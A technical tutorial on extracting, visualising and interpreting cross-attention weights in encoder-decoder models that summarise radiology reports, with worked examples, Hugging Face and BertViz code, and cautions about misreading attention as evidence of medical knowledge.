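# Cross-attention in clinical text summarisation: extracting it, displaying it, and testing what it shows about learned medical facts

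## How an encoder-decoder model summarises a radiology report

Cross-attention is a calculation that links a language model's output to its source text. It occurs in encoder-decoder models, where one network, the encoder, turns the source text into vectors (lists of numbers) and a second, the decoder, generates the output from them piece by piece. For each piece, the decoder takes a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1 and belongs to one position in the source, so a researcher can extract the weights and draw them as lines from output words to source words.

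Researchers have trained encoder-decoder models to summarise radiology reports and examined pictures of their cross-attention weights. In some cases, they concluded from the pictures that the model had learned medical facts, such as which part of the body a disease affects. Whether the pictures support that conclusion depends on what the weights are and how the model arrived at them.

### The task and the data

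The Findings section of a radiology report describes what the image shows, and the Impression section gives the conclusion, often in a single line. In *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2018) cite earlier studies in which more than half of referring physicians read only the Impression. Writing the Impression takes time, and radiologists sometimes leave out something crucial. Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to train a neural network to write the Impression from the Findings. In a blind comparison, a radiologist rated 67 per cent of a sample of its summaries at least as good as the human originals.

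Models process text as tokens: whole words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Call the source tokens $X = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and the output tokens $Y = (y_1, \ldots, y_m)$. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, write the training goal as making this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

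Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training aims to make the model give a high probability, at each step, to the token the radiologist wrote next, given the source and the radiologist's earlier tokens. The sum contains no term for attention, so training adjusts the attention weights to improve prediction, whether or not the resulting pattern makes sense to a doctor.

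Much of this work uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports from one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients from 2011 to 2016. The reports are short, averaging 145 words in a sample of 2,238. Anyone who completes a course on human-subjects research and signs a data use agreement can apply for access.

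Papers often give the number of reports as 227,827 rather than 227,835. The lower figure comes from Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, a companion release with diagnostic labels. The difference matches the eight reports that had no text to label. The usable training set for summarisation is smaller, because many reports lack either the Findings or the Impression. Naznin, Faruq and colleagues (2025), in *CSTRL*, kept 121,975 reports after dropping those, along with any whose Findings had fewer than ten words or whose Impression had fewer than two. The content is also unbalanced, since the labelling software marked about a third of the studies "No Finding", and a stock sentence is often enough of an Impression for a normal chest.

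The summary also depends on which sections go into the source. Zhang and colleagues show an ankle study in which only the background section names the side. A standard model given only the Findings wrote "normal right ankle" about a left ankle. The word "left" was not in the source, so no attention weight could fall on it.

The example here is an invented report short enough to follow token by token. Its Findings, the source, read, "Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion. Consolidation in the right lower lobe." The model's Impression, the output, reads, "Right lower lobe pneumonia." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. Infection is a common cause, though bleeding and some tumours can look the same. The model could have copied "right lower lobe" from the source, but "pneumonia"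 does not occur there. That word is an interpretation, and its attention weights are the ones people most want to see.

### Encoder, decoder and the two kinds of attention

The standard design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The encoder and decoder are each a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised version of each vector.

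An encoder layer has two parts. Self-attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of all the other source tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Over several layers the vectors blend considerably, a process called context mixing. The vector at "effusion" can then hold information from the "No" two words earlier, and the vector at "lobe" can hold information from "consolidation". A line drawn to a source word therefore marks a position whose vector may hold information from anywhere in the report.

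A decoder layer has three parts. Self-attention comes first and attends only to the output so far, because later tokens do not yet exist. Cross-attention then attends to the encoder's final vectors, and a feed-forward network comes last. The model adds the result of each part to the vector that went in, so information from the source is combined with information from the decoder's own earlier words. After "Right lower", for instance, "lobe" is almost inevitable in a chest report, so a decoder could write it with little help from the source.

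### The formula, and one row worked by hand

The attention weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

In cross-attention, each row of $Q$ is a query vector, which the model computes from the decoder's state at one output step. Each row of $K$ is a key vector, which it computes from the encoder's vector for one source token. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match. The model divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, to keep scores from growing as the vectors get longer. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the model with almost no signal to learn from. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each scaled score and divides by the row's total, so the weights are positive and each row sums to 1.

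Take the step at which the decoder writes "pneumonia", and pretend that the source has only three tokens, with scaled scores of 1, 2 and 0. (With $d_k = 64$, the value Vaswani and colleagues used, the raw scores would be 8, 16 and 0.)

| Source token | Scaled score $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| consolidation | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| lobe | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
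| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

The model also computes a third set of vectors, the values $V$, from the encoder's output. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. For this step, the sum is 0.245 times the value vector for "effusion", plus 0.665 times the one for "consolidation", plus 0.090 times the one for "lobe".

Three properties of this row are easy to forget when looking at a picture of it. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. The weights must also sum to 1, so they cannot show that nothing in the source was relevant. Finally, weights are never negative, so they don't show the direction of a word's effect. "Effusion" receives a weight of 0.245 although the report denies that there is one, and a reader cannot tell from that weight whether the word counted for pneumonia, against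 it, or not at all.

Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, and each run, called a head, has its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values. The layer joins the results of all its heads and passes them through one more learned transformation. A common configuration has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single summary comes with 144 tables of cross-attention weights. If every word and full stop counts as one token, the invented report has 16 tokens and its four-word summary has 5. That makes 80 weights per head and 11,520 in all, so anyone displaying them has to choose which to draw.

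*T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes a family of encoder-decoder models from Google in which each decoder layer computes self-attention and cross-attention together, under a single softmax. The weights on the source tokens and the earlier output tokens therefore sum to 1 together. Adding one earlier output token with a scaled score of 2 to the row above lowers the weight on "consolidation" from 0.665 to 0.399 and the total for the three source tokens to 0.601, even though the source scores have not changed. Weights from such a model are not comparable with those from a standard model unless the analyst first rescales the source weights to sum to 1.

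### Where the cross-attention of a BERT2BERT model comes from

Most groups building a summariser start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of general text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on pairs of Findings and Impressions. BERT is a pretrained encoder that learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Rothe, Narayan and Severyn (2019), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Checkpoints for Sequence Generation Tasks*, copied BERT's parameters into both halves of an encoder-decoder model and named the result BERT2BERT. They masked the decoder's self-attention so that it covered only text to the left.

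BERT reads only one text, so it has no cross-attention to copy into a BERT2BERT model. Rothe and colleagues took 195 million of the model's 221 million parameters from BERT and had to initialise the other 26 million, all in the cross-attention, randomly. The model's cross-attention pattern therefore means nothing before fine-tuning. Any regular link between "pneumonia" and "consolidation" in the cross-attention arose while the model was learning to write Impressions.

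The model's medical knowledge, if there is any, did not necessarily arise in cross-attention, because the queries and keys depend on vectors that pretrained networks produce. The pretrained encoder seems to account for much of the model's performance. Rothe and colleagues compared different starting points on a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, using ROUGE-L, a score out of 100 for the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human one. A fully random start gave 24.24. Using BERT for the decoder alone gave 25.65, for the encoder alone 30.80, and for both 30.05. The test used news rather than radiology reports, but the result suggests that a good part of what such a model can do with word meanings is already present in the encoder, and that cross-attention mostly has to learn which parts of the encoder's output to use.

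Google pretrained T5, which many radiology summarisers build on, as a complete encoder-decoder. The encoder received text with stretches missing and the decoder had to supply them, so the cross-attention is already well trained before fine-tuning on radiology reports. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes another option, in which developers copy self-attention parameters into the cross-attention if the encoder and decoder have the same configuration. If the configurations differ, they train the cross-attention from scratch, at first with everything else frozen.

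A model's name does not always show how its weights were initialised. De Padua and Qureshi (2024) say that the summariser in *Leveraging summary of radiology reports with transformers* has learned a few radiology facts. They call it a BERT2BERT model but describe its decoder as "initialized randomly", an arrangement that Rothe and colleagues call BERT2RND. The cross-attention weights start random in both arrangements, but the decoder's other weights come from language pretraining only in BERT2BERT.

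### Which models do this work now

In 2025 and 2026 most of the models that write Impressions are decoder-only, meaning that a single network reads the source and the output as one sequence, with no separate cross-attention to extract. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, gave ten open models of this kind the findings from 4,293 brain MRI reports. DeepSeek-R1, the largest, got every diagnosis right for 87.1 per cent of patients when it had structured findings and clinical information, while models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for about 30 per cent. Researchers still develop encoder-decoder models. Lyu and colleagues trained GatorTronT5-Radio, a T5-style model with up to 3 billion parameters, on clinical notes and then on chest X-ray reports before fine-tuning it to write Impressions. Naznin, Faruq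 and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More?*, joined an image encoder to T5 so that it could use the X-rays as well as the Findings. Speed is one reason to keep using encoder-decoder models. Moll, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Structuring Radiology Reports*, tested models on the related task of sorting free-text reports into a fixed template, and found that the decoder-only Llama-3-70B took more than 400 times as long per report as a BERT2BERT model with 278 million parameters. Fine-tuned decoder-only models scored somewhat higher on the Findings section, but a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines may well prefer the smaller model.

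### Three claims that one picture can suggest

An analyst who finds the row worked out above in one head of a trained summariser might conclude that the model has learned that consolidation is a sign of pneumonia. That conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a weight pattern exists, for example that a particular head in a particular layer put 0.665 of its weight on "consolidation" while the model wrote "pneumonia". Extracting the weights is enough to check this for a single report. Showing that the head behaves this way in general requires many reports and an estimate of how much weight "consolidation" would get anyway.

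A stronger claim is that the attended word influenced the output, so that without it the model would have written something else or given "pneumonia" a lower probability. In the 2018 network of Zhang and colleagues, some of this influence followed from the design, because the network could copy words from the source and used the attention weights as the copying probabilities. If it gave equal probability to copying a word and generating one, a weight of 0.665 on "consolidation" gave that word at least a 33 per cent chance of appearing next. A standard transformer has no such direct route from attention to output. It combines the weighted mix with the results of the other heads and the decoder's own state, and the remaining layers can amplify or cancel the mix's effect. Influence can be tested by changing something, such as deleting the sentence about consolidation and checking whether the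 model still writes "pneumonia".

If deleting "consolidation" from the report also removed "pneumonia" from the summary, that would not establish that the model had learned a medical fact. The two words appear together so often in chest reports that a model that had learned only this association would show the same cross-attention weights and respond to the deletion in the same way. Distinguishing the two explanations requires reports where relying on the association would produce an error, such as one that says the consolidation has cleared or attributes it to bleeding. A model could also hold the fact in its encoder or feed-forward networks and use it correctly, even if none of its 144 cross-attention heads showed anything a doctor would recognise.

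## Extracting the cross-attention weights

Analysts usually extract cross-attention weights with Transformers, an open-source Python library from the company Hugging Face. A summariser computes the weights every time it writes a summary, but the library discards them by default, and its faster settings never assemble them into a table. To get them, the analyst needs to change two settings, then either record the weights as the model writes or feed the finished summary back through the decoder. The easiest mistake is to match a row of weights to the wrong word afterwards.

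### The settings

An attention backend is the code that computes attention. The simplest one, "eager", computes the whole table of weights and holds it in memory, then uses it to mix the value vectors. As Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains, the other backends do the same computation but rearrange it to move less data in and out of memory. FlashAttention, for example, processes the table in small blocks, so it never holds the complete table and cannot return it. The default backend, SDPA, is PyTorch's built-in version and is also designed for speed, so the analyst has to choose "eager" explicitly to extract the weights.

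The following code writes a summary and then extracts its cross-attention weights. The variable `path` is the location of the fine-tuned model and `findings` is the text of the report.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(path)
model = AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained(
    path, attn_implementation="eager")
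model.eval()

src = tok(findings, return_tensors="pt")
ids = model.generate(src.input_ids,
                     attention_mask=src.attention_mask, num_beams=4)

with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(input_ids=src.input_ids,
                attention_mask=src.attention_mask,
                decoder_input_ids=ids[:, :-1],
                output_attentions=True)

cross = torch.stack(out.cross_attentions, dim=1)[0]
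```

If an optimised backend is still on, the weights may be missing. Hugging Face's template for an attention function makes the weights an optional return value, and according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, any field the model has not returned reads as `None`. Some version 4 releases fell back to eager attention and printed a warning, so an old script that never mentions "eager" may have worked then and fail now. The sample code for BertViz, a tool for drawing attention weights, requests them without choosing a backend. Inseq, a toolkit for tracing a model's outputs back to its inputs, stops with an error if the encoder's or decoder's self-attention weights are `None`, and a custom script should do the same for the cross-attention weights.

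Eager attention is slow on long texts. An analyst with many reports can generate the summaries with a faster backend, then switch to eager attention by calling `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` before extracting the weights, without reloading the model. Models that read both images and text accept a separate backend for each component, and any component the analyst doesn't specify uses SDPA.

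These settings match Hugging Face's documentation for releases 5.10 and 5.12. The library changes quickly, and Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists release 5.22.2 on 6 November 2026, so it is worth trying the code on one short report before running it on thousands. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, the eager code stays in each model's own file while the other backends move to a shared interface, so that file is the place to look if a model returns unexpected output.

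### Teacher forcing or recording during generation

The second half of the code uses teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives a fixed summary as input instead of its own predictions one at a time. One pass through the decoder then gives the row of weights for every position. A mask hides later tokens from earlier ones, so each row depends only on the source and the summary up to that point, as it did when the model wrote the summary. The two methods should therefore agree apart from rounding.

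The agreement holds only if the decoder gets the same tokens again. Keeping the token IDs that `generate` returned is safer than saving the summary as text and tokenising it again, because the second tokenisation may differ. The decoder input also has to begin with the start token used in training. The sequence from `generate` already includes it, and Inseq adds it when a user supplies a fixed text. BertViz's sample code only runs the output text through the tokeniser. T5's tokeniser adds an end token but no start token, so with a T5 summariser the sample would put "Right" in the start token's position and slightly change all the later rows.

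Teacher forcing also works on a summary that the model did not write, such as the radiologist's Impression. This is convenient for comparing two models on identical words, but the weights then describe how each model processes a sentence it might never have produced.

To record the weights during generation instead, the analyst passes `output_attentions=True` and `return_dict_in_generate=True` to `generate`. Hugging Face describes the attention output as a tuple with one element per generated token, each itself a tuple with one tensor (a multi-dimensional table) per decoder layer. The weights are therefore indexed by token and then by layer, the reverse of the order in teacher forcing.

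Beam search makes the cross-attention weights harder to use. It keeps several candidate summaries, or beams, and at each step extends each by a token and retains the best-scoring ones. The library stacks the beams along the same dimension as the reports in a batch, so MindNLP, a port of the Transformers code to another framework, gives that dimension's size as the number of reports times the number of beams. In *T5*, a forum thread from veritas2019, a run with four beams returned more cross-attention entries than the summary had tokens. According to the reply, the search runs for extra steps when a discarded candidate is longer than the winner, and the winning summary can be in beam 0 for its first token and beam 3 for its second.

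The output object's `beam_indices` table gives the beam behind each token of the winning summary. Suppose its values for "Right lower lobe pneumonia." are 0, 2, 2, 0, 1. The weights for "pneumonia", the fourth token, are then in beam 0 of the fourth cross-attention entry. An analyst who used beam 1 throughout, because the summary finished there, would get plausible-looking weights from a different candidate, possibly one that became "Right lower lobe atelectasis" (a collapsed part of the lung).

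Version 5 also renamed the beam-search output, so LM-Polygraph, a package for estimating model uncertainty, now has to import it as `GenerateBeamEncoderDecoderOutput`. Teacher forcing is the better choice for most purposes because it gives the same weights for the selected summary regardless of which search method produced it, and it needs no beam table.

### Shapes and sizes

Under teacher forcing, `cross_attentions` holds one tensor per layer, indexed by report in the batch, head, output position and source position. Hugging Face's generic documentation labels both of the last two dimensions "sequence_length", but in cross-attention the rows are output positions and the columns are source positions. The last line of the code stacks the layers and selects the first report, which leaves a single tensor indexed by layer, head, output position and source position.

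For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a source of 250 tokens and an output of 30 tokens, the count for one report is

$$12 \times 12 \times 30 \times 250 = 1{,}080{,}000$$

At four bytes per weight, the cross-attention for this report takes 4.3 megabytes. The same request also returns the encoder's self-attention, which for this report is 144 × 250 × 250 = 9 million weights. It is sensible to delete these immediately if they aren't needed. Storing the cross-attention alone for all 121,975 reports in the training set of Naznin and colleagues would take about 530 gigabytes if every report were this size. Researchers studying many reports therefore have to reduce the weights as they extract them, so they need to decide on word merging and pooling before the main run.

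### The one-position shift

At each step the decoder takes in the latest token and predicts the next. Software usually labels a row of weights with the token that went in, while a reader tends to assume that the label is the token that came out. The invented report from the previous section, with the summary "Right lower lobe pneumonia.", gives these rows:

| Row | Token going in (usual label) | Token predicted |
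|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | Right |
| 2 | Right | lower |
| 3 | lower | lobe |
| 4 | lobe | pneumonia |
| 5 | pneumonia | full stop |
| 6 | full stop | end marker |

The model computes the row labelled "pneumonia" after it has written that word, while it is predicting the full stop. The weights that could have helped it choose "pneumonia" are in the row above, labelled "lobe".

Suppose row 4 is the one worked out earlier, with 0.665 on "consolidation", and row 5 puts 0.70 on the last full stop of the source. A reader who takes the labels at face value would wrongly conclude that the model did not use the consolidation when it diagnosed pneumonia, and that it associates consolidation with the word "lobe". The same mistake can also make the model look better than it should. If row 5 had the large weight on "consolidation", the picture would seem to show the evidence for the diagnosis,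 although the model computed that row too late to affect the diagnosis.

Comparing the number of cross-attention entries with the number of output tokens helps show which token each entry belongs to. In *What the tokens are cross attentions output for?*, another question on Hugging Face's forum, a user had 35 output tokens but only 34 cross-attention entries. The extra token was the start marker, which the decoder receives as a prompt and never predicts. The first entry in such a recording belongs to the prediction of the first real word, so starting the labels at the start marker shifts every label by one.

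Research on translation suggests that the row above may not always be the right one to read. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, used cross-attention to work out which source word each translated word corresponds to. They trained six-layer transformers, averaged the weights across the heads in a layer, and linked each output word to the source word with the highest weight. They compared these links with ones that people had marked by hand. The figures below are alignment error rates, where 0 is perfect agreement, after combining the links from both directions of translation.

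| Row and layer used | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word being predicted, layer 5 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Word being predicted, all layers averaged | 39.8 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| Word going in, layer 3 | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Word going in, all layers averaged | 45.5 | 55.1 | 65.3 |

For all three language pairs, the attention row from the step where the decoder receives a word gave better links than the row from the step where it predicts that word, provided that the analyst also chose the right layer. One reason is that the decoder's state holds clearer information about the word it has just received than about the word it will predict next. Using a small trained network, Chen and colleagues could recover the input word from the state more than 98 per cent of the time at every layer, but the predicted word only 83.5 per cent of the time at the best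 layer.

Which row of weights to use for a word depends on the layer. In German-to-English translation, reading layer 5 as aligning the word being predicted gave an error rate of 33.3, compared with 80.5 when reading it as aligning the word just fed into the decoder. The lower layers mostly attended to the source of the word just fed in, while layer 5 attended to the source of the next word.

Only the predicting row (row 4 in the example) can be relevant to the claim that "consolidation" influenced the choice of "pneumonia", because row 5 did not exist when the model made that choice. Row 5 could still show which source words the model matches with "pneumonia" once it has the word. This is reasonable to study, as long as the write-up doesn't present these matches as the reason for the diagnosis.

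The layer numbers may not carry over either. Chen and colleagues trained their models from scratch on translation, where most words have a counterpart, and a 12-layer summariser that started from BERT or T5 may change over at a different depth. To pick layers without hand-marked links, they trained a second model in the reverse direction and looked for agreement between the two. Summarisation has no good equivalent, because nobody can reconstruct the Findings from a four-word Impression. Copied words are a possible substitute. The words "right lower lobe" occur once in the invented source, so an analyst can check, layer by layer, whether the highest weight lands on the matching word in the row where the model predicts that word or in the row where it is the input.

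### From word pieces to words

A tokeniser may split "Consolidation" into "Consolid" and "ation", and "pneumonia" into "pneum" and "onia". Readers want one weight per pair of words, so the analyst has to combine the weights of the pieces. For a source word, the analyst should add the weights of its pieces, since each is a share of the same total. For an output word, the analyst should average the rows of its pieces, since each row already sums to 1 and adding two would give a total of 2.

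The correct rows must be identified before their weights are merged. For "pneumonia", they are the row that predicted "pneum", where the decoder's input was "lobe", and the row that predicted "onia", where the input was "pneum". If the first row assigns weights of 0.400 and 0.265 to the two pieces of "Consolidation", the whole word's weight in that row is their sum, 0.665. If the second row assigns 0.250 and 0.145, the sum is 0.395. The merged weight between the two words is the average of these sums, 0.530.

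Using only the first piece's row can be badly misleading in chest reports, because the rest of the word doesn't always follow from the first piece. A tokeniser that produces "pneum" for "pneumonia" may well produce it for "pneumothorax" too, which is air between the lung and the chest wall and needs quite different treatment. In that case the second step determines the diagnosis. Keeping the separate rows alongside the average takes little extra effort.

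Adding up the weights of a source word's pieces also favours long words. If a head spread its weight evenly over all the tokens, a disease name split into four pieces would get four times the weight of "lung", which is one piece, only because of how the words were split.

### Pooling heads and layers

Pooling combines the tables from several heads or layers into one. The most common method is the average. With $H$ heads in a layer, $R_w$ for the set of rows that belong to output word $w$, and $S_v$ for the set of pieces in source word $v$, the average with word merging included is

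$$\bar{A}(w,v) = \frac{1}{H\,|R_w|} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in R_w} \sum_{j \in S_v} A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Merging tokens into words and averaging across heads involve only adding and dividing by constants, so the analyst can do either first, and each word's weights still sum to 1. But averaging can hide a specialised head. If one head puts a weight of 0.665 on "consolidation" and the other eleven each put 0.05 on it, the average is 0.101.

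Taking the maximum over heads would keep the 0.665, but the rows would no longer sum to 1. With 144 heads, almost any source word is also likely to get a high value from one of them. The result also depends on whether the maximum comes before or after adding the weights for a word's pieces. If one head puts 0.4 and 0.1 on a word's two pieces and another puts 0.1 and 0.4, taking the maximum for each piece and then adding gives 0.8, while adding within each head first gives 0.5. A paper that reports maximum weights has to state which order it used so that others can reproduce its figures.

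Averaging over layers is riskier than averaging over the heads in one layer, as the translation results show. For French–English, the error rate for the word going in rose from 6.6 with layer 3 alone to 55.1 with all six layers, because the average mixed backward-looking layers with forward-looking ones. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) also found distinct patterns in individual cross-attention layers. It studied T5 and BART, another pretrained encoder-decoder, after fine-tuning them to turn structured data about video games into sentences. The patterns recurred across many inputs and were remarkably similar in the two models. These results are a good reason to examine the layers separately first, and to fix the choice using reports that are not in the final analysis. Experiments on the model's output are needed to determine which kind of pooling best reflects influence.

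### Checks before using the weights

A few quick tests catch most technical faults:

- Every row should sum to 1, apart from rounding. If the sums are off after fine-tuning in the same script, the model may still be in training mode, where dropout sets some weights to zero at random and enlarges the others. Calling `model.eval()` turns this off.
- The number of columns should equal the number of source tokens, including any markers that the tokeniser added, and the number of rows should equal the number of tokens that went into the decoder. It is worth printing both lists next to the table.
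- In a batch of reports of different lengths, the filler tokens at the end of the shorter ones should get a weight of 0. If they don't, the mask is missing or wrong. Hugging Face describes a common slip in which a user writes a custom mask with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "hide". The eager backend adds the mask to the scores, so a 0 hides nothing. Hiding a position takes minus infinity.
- With plain greedy generation, which takes the most probable token each time, the teacher-forced run should predict the same summary again. A different summary means that the source, the start marker or the settings have changed.

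None of these tests detects the one-position shift, because a table with every label off by one row still has the right dimensions and rows that sum to 1. The simplest safeguard is to label each row with both the input token and the predicted token.

Dropping punctuation or markers from the table also means the remaining weights no longer sum to one. If the analyst rescales them, a head that put 95 per cent of its weight on a full stop can appear to focus on "consolidation". The results should therefore include the share of weight removed.

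### Merged attention in T5Gemma 2

The row-sum test has a different meaning for T5Gemma 2, because its self-attention and cross-attention share a softmax. In *T5Gemma 2*, they also share one set of parameters, which the model applies to a single list of the decoder's states $X$ and the encoder's output $H$:

$$K = [X; H]\,W_k \qquad V = [X; H]\,W_v$$

Merging the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention cut the parameter count by 6.5 per cent in Google's tests and lowered the average score by about 0.3 points. The first T5Gemma has separate cross-attention, so the analyst needs to know which T5Gemma generation a summariser is based on.

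With 30 tokens in the decoder and 250 in the source, each head's merged table has 280 columns. The first 30 belong to the output so far and the last 250 to the source. An X-ray in the source adds another 256 columns. Most of the decoder's layers attend to only a limited window of earlier decoder tokens, but *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) confirms that every layer attends to all of the encoder's final states, so every layer has source weights to extract.

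Hugging Face's documentation for *T5Gemma 2* nevertheless lists `decoder_attentions` and `cross_attentions` as separate outputs, in the same standard wording that it uses for other models. The wording doesn't settle whether the second field contains only the source columns or whether its rows sum to 1, so the analyst should check the shape and add up a row. Unless the source weights alone sum to 1, they still need rescaling:

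$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{k \in \text{source}} A_{ik}}$$

The sum in the denominator is worth keeping because rescaling hides how much of the head's weight fell on the source. Suppose the source columns held 0.60 of the weight when the model predicted "pneumonia" and 0.05 when it predicted "lobe". Both rescaled rows would sum to 1, although in the second case nearly all the weight was on the summary's own earlier words.

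## Displaying the weights in BertViz and reading the picture

BertViz is a free Python tool that runs in a notebook and draws attention weights as lines between words. Vig (*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, 2019) built it on Llion Jones's Tensor2Tensor visualiser, which drew encoder-decoder models. Vig adapted the visualiser to BERT and GPT-2, which have no cross-attention. Release 1.1.0 restored encoder-decoder support in 2021, according to the changelog at Safety CLI.

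### The three views

For cross-attention, the head view lists the summary tokens on the left and the source tokens they attend to on the right. A stronger line means a larger weight, while colour only identifies the head. Selecting one summary token hides the other tokens' lines and shades each source token by its weight.

The model view is a grid of thumbnails with one row per layer and one column per head. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it and makes the tokens readable.

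The neuron view draws the individual entries of the query and key vectors, but it can't display cross-attention. Hugging Face's library doesn't return queries and keys, so Vig had to modify the model code, and did this only for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT).

### Passing in the weights

BertViz needs the weights and two lists of labels. The following code continues from the extraction code above and saves the model view as a web page.

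```python
from bertviz import model_view, head_view

src_tokens = tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(src.input_ids[0])
went_in = tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(ids[0, :-1])
came_out = tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(ids[0, 1:])
labels = [f"{a} > {b}" for a, b in zip(went_in, came_out)]

page = model_view(cross_attention=out.cross_attentions,
                  encoder_tokens=src_tokens,
                  decoder_tokens=labels,
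                  include_layers=[4, 5],
                  html_action="return")

with open("report.html", "w", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    f.write(page.data)
```

The double labels, such as "lobe > pneumonia", help the reader account for the one-position shift. Without `html_action="return"`, BertViz displays the picture in the notebook but returns nothing to save. The saved page opens in any browser, but it contains the full text of the report, so sending it to a colleague means sending patient data.

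The weights passed to BertViz must be `out.cross_attentions`, for one report at a time. BertViz rejects the stacked tensor `cross` because it no longer has the batch dimension. The error message includes advice to set `output_attentions=True`, which doesn't help here because the setting is already on.

Long reports slow BertViz down, since a source of 250 tokens can mean more than a million lines, one for each weight counted earlier. BertViz's documentation warns that the notebook service Colab may disconnect on long inputs, and recommends `include_layers`, which works in the head and model views. Keeping two layers of 12 heads cuts the total to 180,000 lines. The model view also accepts `include_heads`. Neither filter shortens the column of 250 source tokens, which is hard to read. Adding up the weights within each source sentence and passing the sentences as labels makes the column shorter.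 The rows still sum to 1, but long sentences, like long words, tend to get larger totals because they contain more tokens.

BertViz is stable and rarely updated. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded no code changes between August 2023 and April 2025. Release 1.4.1 seems to date from June 2025, three years after 1.4.0, and was still the newest in October 2026. The latest recorded code change is from 8 January 2026. Slow development matters less for BertViz than for most tools because its head and model views need only numbers and labels. The extraction code is more likely to break because it depends on Hugging Face's library, which changes faster.

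### From the model view to the numbers

The model view is the place to start, because a head's thumbnail gives a rough idea of what the head does. A head that matches copied words produces roughly parallel lines from "Right lower lobe" in the summary to the same words in the source. If every output token attends to the same source position, the lines converge on a point. If a head spreads its weight thinly, its thumbnail looks almost blank. Vig used the view this way to find heads in BERT that link two sentences; their thumbnails are cross-hatched.

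The next step is to open a candidate head in the head view and select one output word. The row for "pneumonia" is labelled "lobe > pneumonia". BertViz numbers layers and heads from zero, so `layer=5` is the sixth layer.

```python
head_view(cross_attention=out.cross_attentions,
          encoder_tokens=src_tokens, decoder_tokens=labels,
          layer=5, heads=[3])

weights, places = cross[5, 3, 3].topk(5)
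for w, j in zip(weights, places):
    print(src_tokens[int(j)], round(w.item(), 3))
```

The last three lines print the five largest weights in the row. This is useful because few people can tell a weight of 0.5 from 0.6 by the strength of a line, and twenty faint lines of 0.03 add up to more than one clear line of 0.5. The printed weights also show how much of the row's weight went to punctuation and markers, which often receive most of it.

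### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention while contributing little to the output. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured this effect in cross-attention. They ran 1,000 English sentences through NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, and added up the weights over all layers, heads and output steps. When the model translated into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, the marker at the end of the source received between 78 and 87 per cent of the weight, and the actual words together received between 9 and 17 per cent.

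The low contribution comes from the value vectors, since a weight of 0.70 on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the weighted sum. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German-to-English model five times from different random starts. In four runs the model shrank the value vector of the source sentence's end marker, and in the other it shrank that of the final full stop. A list of sinks from one summariser may therefore be wrong for another, even if the two differ only in their random start.

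When the decoder puts its weight on such a token, it can continue from its own earlier words and take very little from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this when the model wrote "gentlemen" after "ladies and". They also found that prepositions and similar words put more than half their weight on the closing tokens 49 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for nouns and 7 per cent for numbers. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a high correlation in almost every layer between the weight on the end marker and the share of information coming from the decoder's own state, which supports this reading. A radiology summariser might well behave the same way at "lobe" in "Right lower lobe", where a strong line to the separator would mean that the decoder hardly needed the source.

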